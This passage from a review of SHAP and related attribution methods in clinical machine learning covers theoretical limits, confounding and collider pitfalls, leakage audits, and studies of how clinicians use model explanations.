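where both are worst-case figures over all the models considered. A rule that recognises every rising model with a probability of at least 80% will therefore also call some falling model "rising" at least 80% of the time. A weighted coin would do as well.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and that the background includes values further away. It also assumes that the type of model can represent functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks can. It therefore does not cover yes-or-no features such as sex, or XGBoost with ordinary trees, whose predictions change in steps. The result also describes the worst case, so it does not mean that every SHAP chart of a neural network is uninformative.

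Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance in a very simple family of models. One member of the family is f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take a patient with x = 1 and a background in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The slope at the patient's value is 2a − 1, and the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Across the family, they prove that the SHAP value has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

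Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output about as well as random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. They suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For a clinical model with a few dozen features, this takes little computing and answers the question directly.

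Günther and colleagues call an explanation of a patient's prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that the prediction alone would allow. Assuming continuous features, they prove that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth.

The proof uses the fact that a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient. If measurements are continuous, other real patients almost never share an exact value. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put the inputs that do share a value in separate regions too narrow to contain any other patient. It can then produce any SHAP values for this patient and any predictions for a finite list of other patients. A tree of limited depth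 has too few leaves to do this.

The positive half of the theorem gives clinical users little reassurance. Karim and colleagues' XGBoost model has 300 trees with up to five questions each, so a single equivalent tree could need a depth of 1,500. For trees of depth K, the proof relies on samples of more than 2ᴷ patients, which here is about 10⁴⁵¹. An explanation also counts as "informative" even if it rules out only a few predictions in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues prove in their work on explanation cards that SHAP values become informative for complex models too if they come with a guarantee that they stay within narrow limits for similar patients. This is a good reason to publish the range of values among similar patients beside each bar.

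### When an unused value gets the largest bar

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it does not appear in any minimal set of the patient's values that guarantees the output. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they give a small logical model in which the irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value.

Their model can represent a program that requests a repeat blood test if exactly one of three results is abnormal, unless the patient has already had a repeat. For a patient with three normal results and no earlier repeat, the output is 0, meaning no request. The three normal results guarantee this output, whether or not the patient has had a repeat. If any one result were abnormal instead, the output would be 1.

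Suppose all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely. Three of them trigger a request, so the baseline is 3/16. The contribution of "no earlier repeat" depends on when it joins the other features:

- If it comes first, it raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, a gain of 3/16. This happens in a quarter of the orders.
- If one or two of the results come before it, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. This happens in half of the orders.
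- If all three results come before it, it adds nothing.

The irrelevant feature has a SHAP value of 1/4 × 3/16 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.172. Each normal result has a value of −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the longest bar in the chart.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures something different. Their definition identifies which values are enough to fix this patient's output, whereas SHAP measures how the average output moves from the baseline as the patient's values become known. Before the results are known, learning that there was no earlier repeat does make a request more likely. The signs also help, because the three negative bars point towards the actual output of 0 and the irrelevant feature's positive bar points away from it.

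Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and their signs do not always help to tell the two apart. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant logical functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across individual inputs, this happened in about 10% of cases. In about 1%, the two features also had the same sign, and in fewer than 0.2%, the irrelevant feature had the largest value of all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for any larger number of features. These results do not show how common the problem is in clinical models, which usually respond more smoothly than a random logical function.

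Even with an ordinary decision tree, SHAP can give credit to a feature the tree doesn't use for that patient. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a model checks one feature to decide which of two others to use. For instance, a tree might use oxygen level for ventilated patients and breathing rate for everyone else. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely, a ventilated patient with a normal oxygen level and a fast breathing rate gets a SHAP value of +0.125 for breathing rate, even though the tree doesn't use breathing rate for ventilated patients.

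The defense of SHAP is mathematically correct, but it does not justify the usual reading of the chart, that the longest bar is the main reason for the prediction. An analyst can guard against that reading by varying each highly ranked feature across its plausible range, with the patient's other values fixed, and printing the resulting range of predictions beside the feature's bar. Varying "no earlier repeat" or the ventilated patient's breathing rate would not change the prediction.

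## Why a high attribution does not identify a cause or a treatment target

A large SHAP value for lactate can prompt three different claims:

- The model used lactate to calculate this patient's risk.
- Patients with high lactate die more often.
- Lowering a patient's lactate would make death less likely.

SHAP and LIME address only the claim about the model. Checking the association requires outcome data from real patients, and checking the effect of lowering lactate requires a trial or a careful causal analysis.

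The name "interventional SHAP" adds to the confusion, because the method intervenes only on the numbers entered into the model. Günther and colleagues say these values are commonly misinterpreted as real-world causal relationships. Some clinical papers now warn against this. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), a study of fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. But causal terms are still used loosely. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), a study of bleeding in the brain, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", even though that section states that SHAP does not infer causality.

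### Pneumonia and asthma

In the best-known example, asthma appeared to protect patients with pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which took place in the mid-1990s and aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

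The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

An attribution can describe a model accurately and still be dangerous as a guide to treatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 have asthma. All 100 get intensive care, and 5% of them die. The other 900 do not get it, and 10% of them die. The average risk is 9.5%, so a model that uses only asthma gives an asthma patient a risk of 5% and asthma an attribution of −4.5 percentage points. Both numbers are correct. But if 20% of the asthma patients would die without intensive care, and a hospital sent all 100 home because of their low predicted risk, 20 of them would die instead of 5.

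Adding intensive care as a feature would not help, because in these records it has the same value as asthma for every patient. No analysis of the 1,000 patients alone could separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the treatment.

The project's researchers knew ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had a low death rate because of aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

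Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with some pairwise interactions to 14,199 of the patients, 11% of whom had died. The model again linked asthma to a lower risk of death. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspect that patients in these two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana (2022) says a model with these patterns is good for health insurance but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict how many patients will die under current care, but a doctor has to decide whether to change that care.

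### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 older patients, 200 are frail. The death rate is 20% among the frail patients and 5% among the others. The hospital does not record frailty, but it records walking frames, which 80% of the frail patients and 10% of the others use. About 15% of the frame users die, compared with 8% of all patients, so a model that uses only this feature gives it an attribution of +0.07 for a frame user. The higher death rate among frame users is due to frailty, so taking the frames away would not save anyone.

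Recording the confounder does not always solve the problem. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in SHAP's documentation). Advertising had no effect on renewal, but the company advertised more to heavy users and after recent upgrades, and both usage and upgrades did affect renewal. The XGBoost model included usage and upgrades as features, yet SHAP still ranked advertising among the top three of eight features. This happened because XGBoost tends to produce simple models, and advertising summarised several real causes in one number.

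SHAP came close to the true effect for one feature, the state of the economy, which was independent of the other measured features and of any hidden causes. A treatment assigned at random in a trial would be independent in the same way, but most features in hospital records are not.

### Treatments as features

Doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is, so a helpful drug can look harmful. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, give the example of targeted cancer drugs, which often improve survival but which doctors are more likely to prescribe for advanced disease. With invented numbers for 200 patients:

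| Stage | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Late | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Treated patients die less often at each stage but more often overall. The average risk is 25.5%, so a model whose only input is the drug gives it an attribution of +0.075 for a treated patient.

If the model also includes the stage and reproduces the death rates in the table, the sign of the drug's attribution for a treated late-stage patient depends on the version of SHAP. The attribution is −0.04 with interventional SHAP but about +0.03 with conditional SHAP, because knowing that a patient received the drug suggests late-stage disease. Neither value is the drug's effect, which is to lower this patient's risk by 10 percentage points if stage is the only confounder.

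The same caution applies to studies of who responds to a drug. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026), a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, notes that its most influential predictors may only be markers of severe disease or complex treatment.

### Tests that doctors order because they are worried

A test result in a record also shows that somebody decided to order the test. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea nitrogen of 0 usually meant that nobody had measured it. The additive model predicted a lower risk for these patients, although skipping the test would not make anyone safer. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who looked healthy.

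*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of daily rhythms in health records, reports that even the time of day at which a test is ordered predicts death, in some cases more strongly than the test result does. Hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so a sample taken at another hour often means that a patient has suddenly become worse.

Doctors order some tests because they already suspect a complication. Researchers can estimate how much a model gains from such tests by excluding outcomes recorded soon afterwards. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 2.8 million blood test results from 3,905 patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which complications would be recorded within two years. Some of the tests may have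 been part of the investigation that led to the diagnosis, so the team repeated the evaluation without complications recorded in the first 90 days after the tests. The AUROC fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections and 0.030 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, but hardly changed for death. Some of the fall occurred because the exclusion also removed patients with recurring infections. Most of the model's predictive ability therefore did not depend on investigations already under way, but this does not show that any of the blood results caused a complication.

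### Documentation habits

In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and none had a recorded value between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and coded it as 0. Caruana and colleagues noticed this only because the model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape. A hospital that entered a true rate of 80 would be giving the model a value that never appeared in its training data.

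Free-text notes depend even more on what clinicians choose to write. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, 2026) used a language model to rate the severity of 13 symptoms from the notes of patients with an implanted nerve stimulator. They then trained a tree-based model to predict one symptom's severity from the others, and applied SHAP to it. More severe anxiety and self-harm lowered the predicted severity of suicidal ideation.

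A clinician who took this as a fact about patients might worry less about someone who is anxious and self-harming. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the finding to documentation. In a complex visit, clinicians may emphasise some co-occurring symptoms over others, which changes how the model handles them. The data also had few examples of some severity levels of suicidal ideation, which made the results for that symptom unstable. Its prediction error was the largest of the five symptoms they modelled.

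This explanation is plausible, but the article does not test it directly. Thakkar and colleagues also treat the SHAP patterns that matched clinical knowledge as support for their severity ratings. But the same documentation habits could have produced those patterns, for example if clinicians who ask about one symptom routinely ask about another.

### Colliders

A collider is something that two other factors both cause. The two causes may be unrelated, but they become associated once a model takes the collider into account. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

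Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrates average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, but both raise glucose. From these assumptions, the best possible prediction is

Log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3)

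For three patients who all have a glucose of 130, this formula and conditional SHAP give:

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Predicted probability of diabetes | SHAP value of glucose | SHAP value of carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 97% | +0.42 | +0.40 |
| 60 g | 21% | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 90 g | 0.2% | −0.06 | −0.09 |

A large breakfast lowers the model's predicted risk of diabetes because it provides another explanation for high glucose, not because it protects against the disease. The model is right to use breakfast this way, and the SHAP values describe it correctly. Interventional SHAP values for carbohydrates also fall as breakfast gets larger.

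Martin and Haufe found the same problem in a second simulation, where a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. When the model also used glucose and average blood sugar, SHAP assigned negative values to high body mass index.

Their remedy, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. It defines the importance of feature X in the context of a set of features S as

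E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the outcome, E is the average, and do(S) means that somebody sets the features in S instead of observing them. If a doctor set a patient's glucose with a drip, the reading would not be evidence of whether the patient had diabetes. Knowing how many carbohydrates the patient ate at breakfast would not help to interpret it, so carbohydrates get a value of zero.

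This correction has drawbacks. The attribution for glucose stays the same, so the attributions for the patient who ate 30 grams add up to 0.42, although the prediction is 0.82 above the average. This means the sum check for ordinary SHAP values no longer works. A cc-Shapley chart would also not show that the prediction depends on breakfast, which an engineer would want to know. The correction does not identify treatment targets either. Glucose still gets a large attribution, but in this example the glucose level is a result of diabetes, so lowering it would not remove the disease.

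### Describing a model and explaining a disease

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, argue that misleading patterns of this kind are a normal result of explaining prediction models. They use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing patterns in data, predicting outcomes for new patients, and explaining outcomes by identifying their causes. Training fits a model's predictions to recorded outcomes, using any association that improves the fit. An account of how the model works therefore describes its training data, even though the field calls it an explanation.

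To illustrate this, they simulated 20,000 hospital patients with suspected kidney disease and trained an XGBoost model on four features. The model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 further simulated patients. Because Carriero and colleagues had written the causal rules themselves, they could compare them with the SHAP chart:

| Feature | True role in the simulation | SHAP result | Reason for the mismatch |
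|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Least important feature | The model already has high blood pressure as a feature |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients get lower values | All the patients are in hospital, and both age and kidney disease lead to admission |
| Insulin | No effect | Most important feature | Diabetes causes both insulin treatment and kidney disease, and the model lacks it |

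Someone who used the chart to guide treatment might ignore smoking and stop patients' insulin, which would probably harm the patients. The simulation shows that a good model can produce such a chart, but it does not show how often real models do.

Carriero and colleagues also conclude that SHAP charts are a poor way to judge whether a model makes sense. In their example, the reversed effect of age correctly describes hospital patients and could improve predictions in similar hospitals. In the pneumonia project, a surprising sign did expose a real danger, but the two cases differ in how people would use the model. A surprising sign is a reason to find out how the pattern arose and whether the planned use would change it, as sending asthma patients home would.

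Interpretable models, such as regressions, have the same problem. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for interpreting every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect. The assumptions needed for a causal estimate usually hold for at most one variable in the model, such as the treatment under study.

In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, Komatsu (2026) recommends a more modest use of SHAP, to generate hypotheses, along with comparing several models and confirming the findings in independent data. These checks would catch patterns due to chance but not the insulin result, because diabetes would produce the same association at any other hospital whose model left it out.

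### Causal versions of SHAP

Several versions of SHAP use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. One of them, asymmetric Shapley values, drops the rule that all orders of the features count equally. An analyst can, for example, count only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10%, adds 20 percentage points for high blood pressure, and ignores smoking. Half the patients smoke, and 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, so the average predicted risk is 18%. A smoker with high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 30%, and interventional SHAP attributes all 12 points of the difference to blood pressure. A version of SHAP that uses a causal diagram can credit causes before their effects. If the analyst draws an arrow from smoking to blood pressure, smoking gets 4 points, because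 the average predicted risk among smokers is 22%, and blood pressure gets the other 8. If the analyst reverses the arrow, blood pressure gets all 12. The association between the two features is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from data on them alone which arrow is right.

Other versions need even more information. *Causal Shapley Values* separates direct from indirect effects but needs the complete causal graph, as Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal SHAP*. Carriero and colleagues note that such a graph is rarely available for clinical models with many features. Martin and Haufe's method also needs one and must fit two models for every feature in every context, so the computation grows very quickly as features are added.

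Ng and colleagues try to learn the graph from the data. Their software starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link when a statistical test finds the two independent, given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can, estimates the strength of each, and reduces the attributions of features with weak causal effects on the outcome. The standard form of this search assumes that the data include every common cause. The data in the kidney example omit diabetes, so the software would keep a link between insulin and kidney disease and might treat insulin as a cause.

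To find out whether one treatment works, researchers are better off studying it directly. Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning when the data include the confounders. For the cancer drug, one model would predict who receives it from stage, age and other confounders, and another would predict death from the same features. A final model would test whether the first model's prediction errors are related to the second's. In the subscription example, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals. The method cannot correct for unmeasured confounders, which is the main reason to run a randomised trial.

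### Finding leaks and shortcuts

Attributions remain useful for finding faults in a model, because for this we only need to know that the model used a feature. They can expose shortcuts, such as relying on a hospital's note template, and leakage, where a feature reveals the outcome or a decision that follows from that outcome.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict next-day discharge from clinical notes. Their data covered 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, of which 438 ended the next day. Although the team had filtered the notes by date, the words with the highest SHAP values included "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Some notes contained phrases such as "likely home tomorrow", so the model could repeat a decision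 the surgical team had already made.

The team masked high-ranking words of this kind in the training notes and trained the model again. They left the test notes unchanged:

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Recall (share of next-day discharges found) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that were right) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (average squared error of the probabilities, lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

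For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the new model found 57 instead of 68, but it made about 29 false predictions instead of 43. Its probabilities were also more accurate. Cho and colleagues consider the lower AUROC acceptable because the new model relies less on discharge plans.

The audit is weaker evidence for SHAP than it appears. The team masked a word only if it was also on a list of discharge terms they had written beforehand, so they could have masked the whole list without SHAP. They did not compare the results with those from masking random words, and they acknowledge that some of the masked words may have reflected legitimate planning.

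The date filter may also have strengthened the shortcut. For patients who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which is when a doctor would write "home tomorrow". For patients who left the day after surgery, it kept notes from the day before discharge because that was the day of the operation. Discharge words would therefore predict next-day discharge partly because of how the team selected the notes. A SHAP chart can draw attention to such a word, but to find out why it predicts the outcome, researchers have to check when each note entered the record and which notes the filter removed.

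## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

A doctor who sees a SHAP chart may like it, understand it, follow the model's advice and make a better decision, but none of these guarantees the others. In the three-factor example, a doctor may find the bars clear and still mistake the one for low blood pressure for the effect of correcting it, which is twice as large as the bar shows. The doctor may also treat the patient as high-risk because the model predicts 70%, which helps only if that figure is about right.

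Questionnaires can show whether clinicians like an explanation and think they understand it, but testing whether they do understand it requires questions with correct answers. To see whether an explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow the model's advice, researchers have to compare decisions made with the prediction alone to decisions made with the prediction and the explanation. To see whether the explanation improves decisions, they also need to know which decisions were right.

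### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Clinicians tend to prefer SHAP charts when researchers show them several kinds of explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia to review predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed admission. Every case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted to cases similar to the patient's, and a Bayesian network, which is a readable model that links features through probabilities.

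SHAP got the best ratings for being understandable and helping with decisions. Infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their reviews. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in mind. The Bayesian network came last, so a model that is readable in principle can still be hard for clinicians to read.

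The preference for SHAP was stronger in cardiology. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a planned warning system for worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 interviewees ranked SHAP first, ahead of a rule with two thresholds and a table of changes in blood values that would lower the predicted risk.

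Participants liked the bars and colours, and ten said the chart matched their clinical view, which is evidence of plausibility. Nine also commented positively on what they took from the chart about the model's accuracy, although SHAP values contain no information about whether a prediction is right. Each participant saw one patient and made no treatment decision, so it is not possible to tell from the interviews whether the preferred chart would improve care.

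An expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, was less receptive to LIME. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) report in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* that the data scientists found the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians said they would need too much time to work out how several features combined to make a patient high-risk.

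### What people understand

One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Seven of the 15 participants were confused about some part of the SHAP chart, such as its axis labels or units. The interviewers reported that a brief explanation cleared this up, but they did not test what participants then understood.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students on explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used Occlusion-1, a method that resets one feature to a healthy baseline value and reports the change in risk, as in a deletion test.

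Participants had to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For SHAP, the estimated chance of a right answer was about 32% for the public and 24% for the students. For Occlusion-1, it was about 24% for the public and 39% for the students. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature, which had the longest bar, in at least three of four explanations.

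The public and the students both felt they understood Occlusion-1 explanations written as sentences better than SHAP charts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.6 for the sentences and 5.6 for the SHAP charts, and the students rated theirs at 6.7 and 6.2. Occlusion-1 charts did not clearly do better than SHAP charts, so using sentences may have mattered more than the explanation method.

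Even explanations written in plain sentences can mislead. For a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the text attributed about 31 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 29 to age, 22 to indigestion, 18 to smoking and 11 to loss of appetite. These add up to about 111 points, more than the predicted risk, because each is the effect of changing one feature alone. Treating them as shares of the risk is the opposite mistake to treating SHAP values as the effects of changing a feature.

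Clinicians may also be unable to use a chart because they do not work with its features. In interviews published in 2025, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany looked at a SHAP display for a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a severe wasting of the body, in people with lung cancer. The features were measurements of muscles, organs and fat from PET/CT scans. Seven said they knew all the features and five knew some, but several knew little more than the names.

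Ten of the 13 clinicians said they could not use the display to judge whether an alert was valid. The only two who said they could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but would not normally discuss the alert with the patient. Seven of the 13 had earlier called an explanation essential, so asking clinicians whether they want an explanation is a poor way to find out whether they can use one.

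### Whether explanations make doctors follow advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases of sepsis. The doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw 16 patients, divided among four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI suggestion with a simple display of feature importance. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from the one given without advice:

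| Information shown | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI suggestion changed doctors' prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation. Adding the explanation did not increase the suggestion's influence, possibly because the suggestion alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to it. Some doctors also said the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

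On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0, but these ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor followed advice that came with an explanation. The experiment could not measure whether the prescriptions improved, because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis.

Rago and colleagues describe an earlier study in which general practitioners saw a bar chart of the QCancer algorithm's feature weights. The chart did not increase their trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice.

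*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied CORONET, a tool already available online that uses a random forest to recommend whether to admit a patient with both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients using only the tool's recommendation and severity score. They then judged five more with a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

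Adding the explanation did not significantly change average trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the tool reached its recommendation. Individual reactions differed, with 34% of participants more satisfied with the explained version and 23% less satisfied. Most participants (57%) reported no change in their understanding of when and why the tool gave wrong recommendations, and 17% reported understanding this less.

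### What happens when the model is wrong

Two of the CORONET patients tested whether professionals would overrule bad advice. The tool recommended sending both home, but both needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. One appeared without an explanation and the other with one:

| Result | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 15 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
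| Median time when agreeing with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Median time when disagreeing with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Four fewer people made the mistake when they had an explanation, but this is weak evidence that the explanation helped. The two patients had different problems, and everyone saw the explained cases after practising on the others.

Over-reliance was at least as high in the Pavia study. Each clinician saw five correct and five incorrect predictions and knew that some were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% on average. Even if they accepted all five correct predictions, they also accepted an average of 3.6 incorrect ones. Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done, and some of these cases may have been borderline. All the clinicians saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations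 caused the over-reliance.

The MHRA's expert group also discussed a pilot study in which eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients for heart attack risk. The clinicians first judged the risk themselves, then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and explanations, including LIME charts. Before seeing these, most clinicians correctly identified all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients.

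The clinicians disagreed with the network on six patients and switched to its answer on five. Overall accuracy rose, mainly because they stopped overestimating risk. But they also accepted the network's wrong classification of a high-risk patient as low-risk, which the regulators saw as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The pilot had no group that saw the prediction alone, so neither the gain nor the error can be attributed to the explanations.

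*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a model's estimates separately from the effect of its explanations. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation made of similar parts of earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second reduction was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

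Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, meaning that clinicians rely on the model when its estimate is better than their own and not when it is worse. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of images when clinicians saw the estimate alone and 69% when they also saw explanations, but again the difference was not significant. This measure is more useful than simple agreement because a clinician who always agrees with the model also agrees with its mistakes.

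### Why an explanation may not expose an error

In theory, a doctor who receives bad advice will look at the explanation, notice something odd and reject the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for signs of this in a hospital simulation suite. Nineteen intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in six sepsis scenarios. A bedside screen showed safe doses in four scenarios and dangerously high or low doses in the other two. The screen also showed four explanations.

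In a study of 19 doctors, their eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The average for each explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe suggestions than from the safe ones, while their fluid doses were about as far from both. They may have rejected the unsafe vasopressor doses simply because they knew what a normal dose looked like.

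The experiment could not show whether good explanations help doctors recognize bad advice, because each scenario used the same explanations for safe and unsafe advice. It does show a difficulty for doctors, who learn to recognize a dangerous dose through training and practice but have not been taught to recognize a wrong SHAP chart. Accurate models can also produce different charts for the same patient, as the hepatitis study showed for LIME, so an unfamiliar chart is not necessarily a sign of error. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

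A wrong prediction can also have a sensible explanation. In the MHRA workshops, the neural network predicted with 97% confidence that a low-risk patient was high-risk. LIME attributed this to age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and high body weight. The group accepted these as clinically valid reasons, and these factors may well have produced the prediction. The performance table gave a better warning, since it showed that only 43% of the patients the network labelled high-risk were high-risk.

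The CORONET cases also show that a SHAP chart has no bar for a problem the model does not consider. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it was not designed to recognise the chemotherapy complications that made admission necessary. A doctor who concentrates on the bars may forget to look for such problems.

Explanations may also strengthen a first impression. When participants agreed with CORONET, they decided about ten seconds faster with an explanation than without. Wysocki and colleagues see this as a risk of confirmation bias, in which people notice the features that support their view and overlook the rest. Practice could also explain the faster decisions, because the explained cases came last, but it would not explain why participants who disagreed with the tool took longer with an explanation. That second difference was not statistically significant.

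Studies of images and text provide further evidence that explanations can fail to correct errors, but they did not test SHAP on tabular data. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that heat maps on chest X-rays did not reliably protect clinicians from the errors of deliberately biased models. An August 2026 study in Nature Medicine tested a language model's written explanations on people diagnosing skin conditions from photographs.

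According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI answers lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. Explanations also often made them more confident in the wrong answer. Primary care doctors resisted wrong explanations better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI prediction alone and by 17.7% with the explanation added, but the difference was not statistically significant.

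### Which designs helped, and for whom

Explanations did help the doctors in the skin study in one way, by making their confidence better match whether they were right. This could matter in practice if it leads an unsure doctor to ask a colleague or order another test. Lay people did not get this benefit, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to question a convincing description of a skin lesion.

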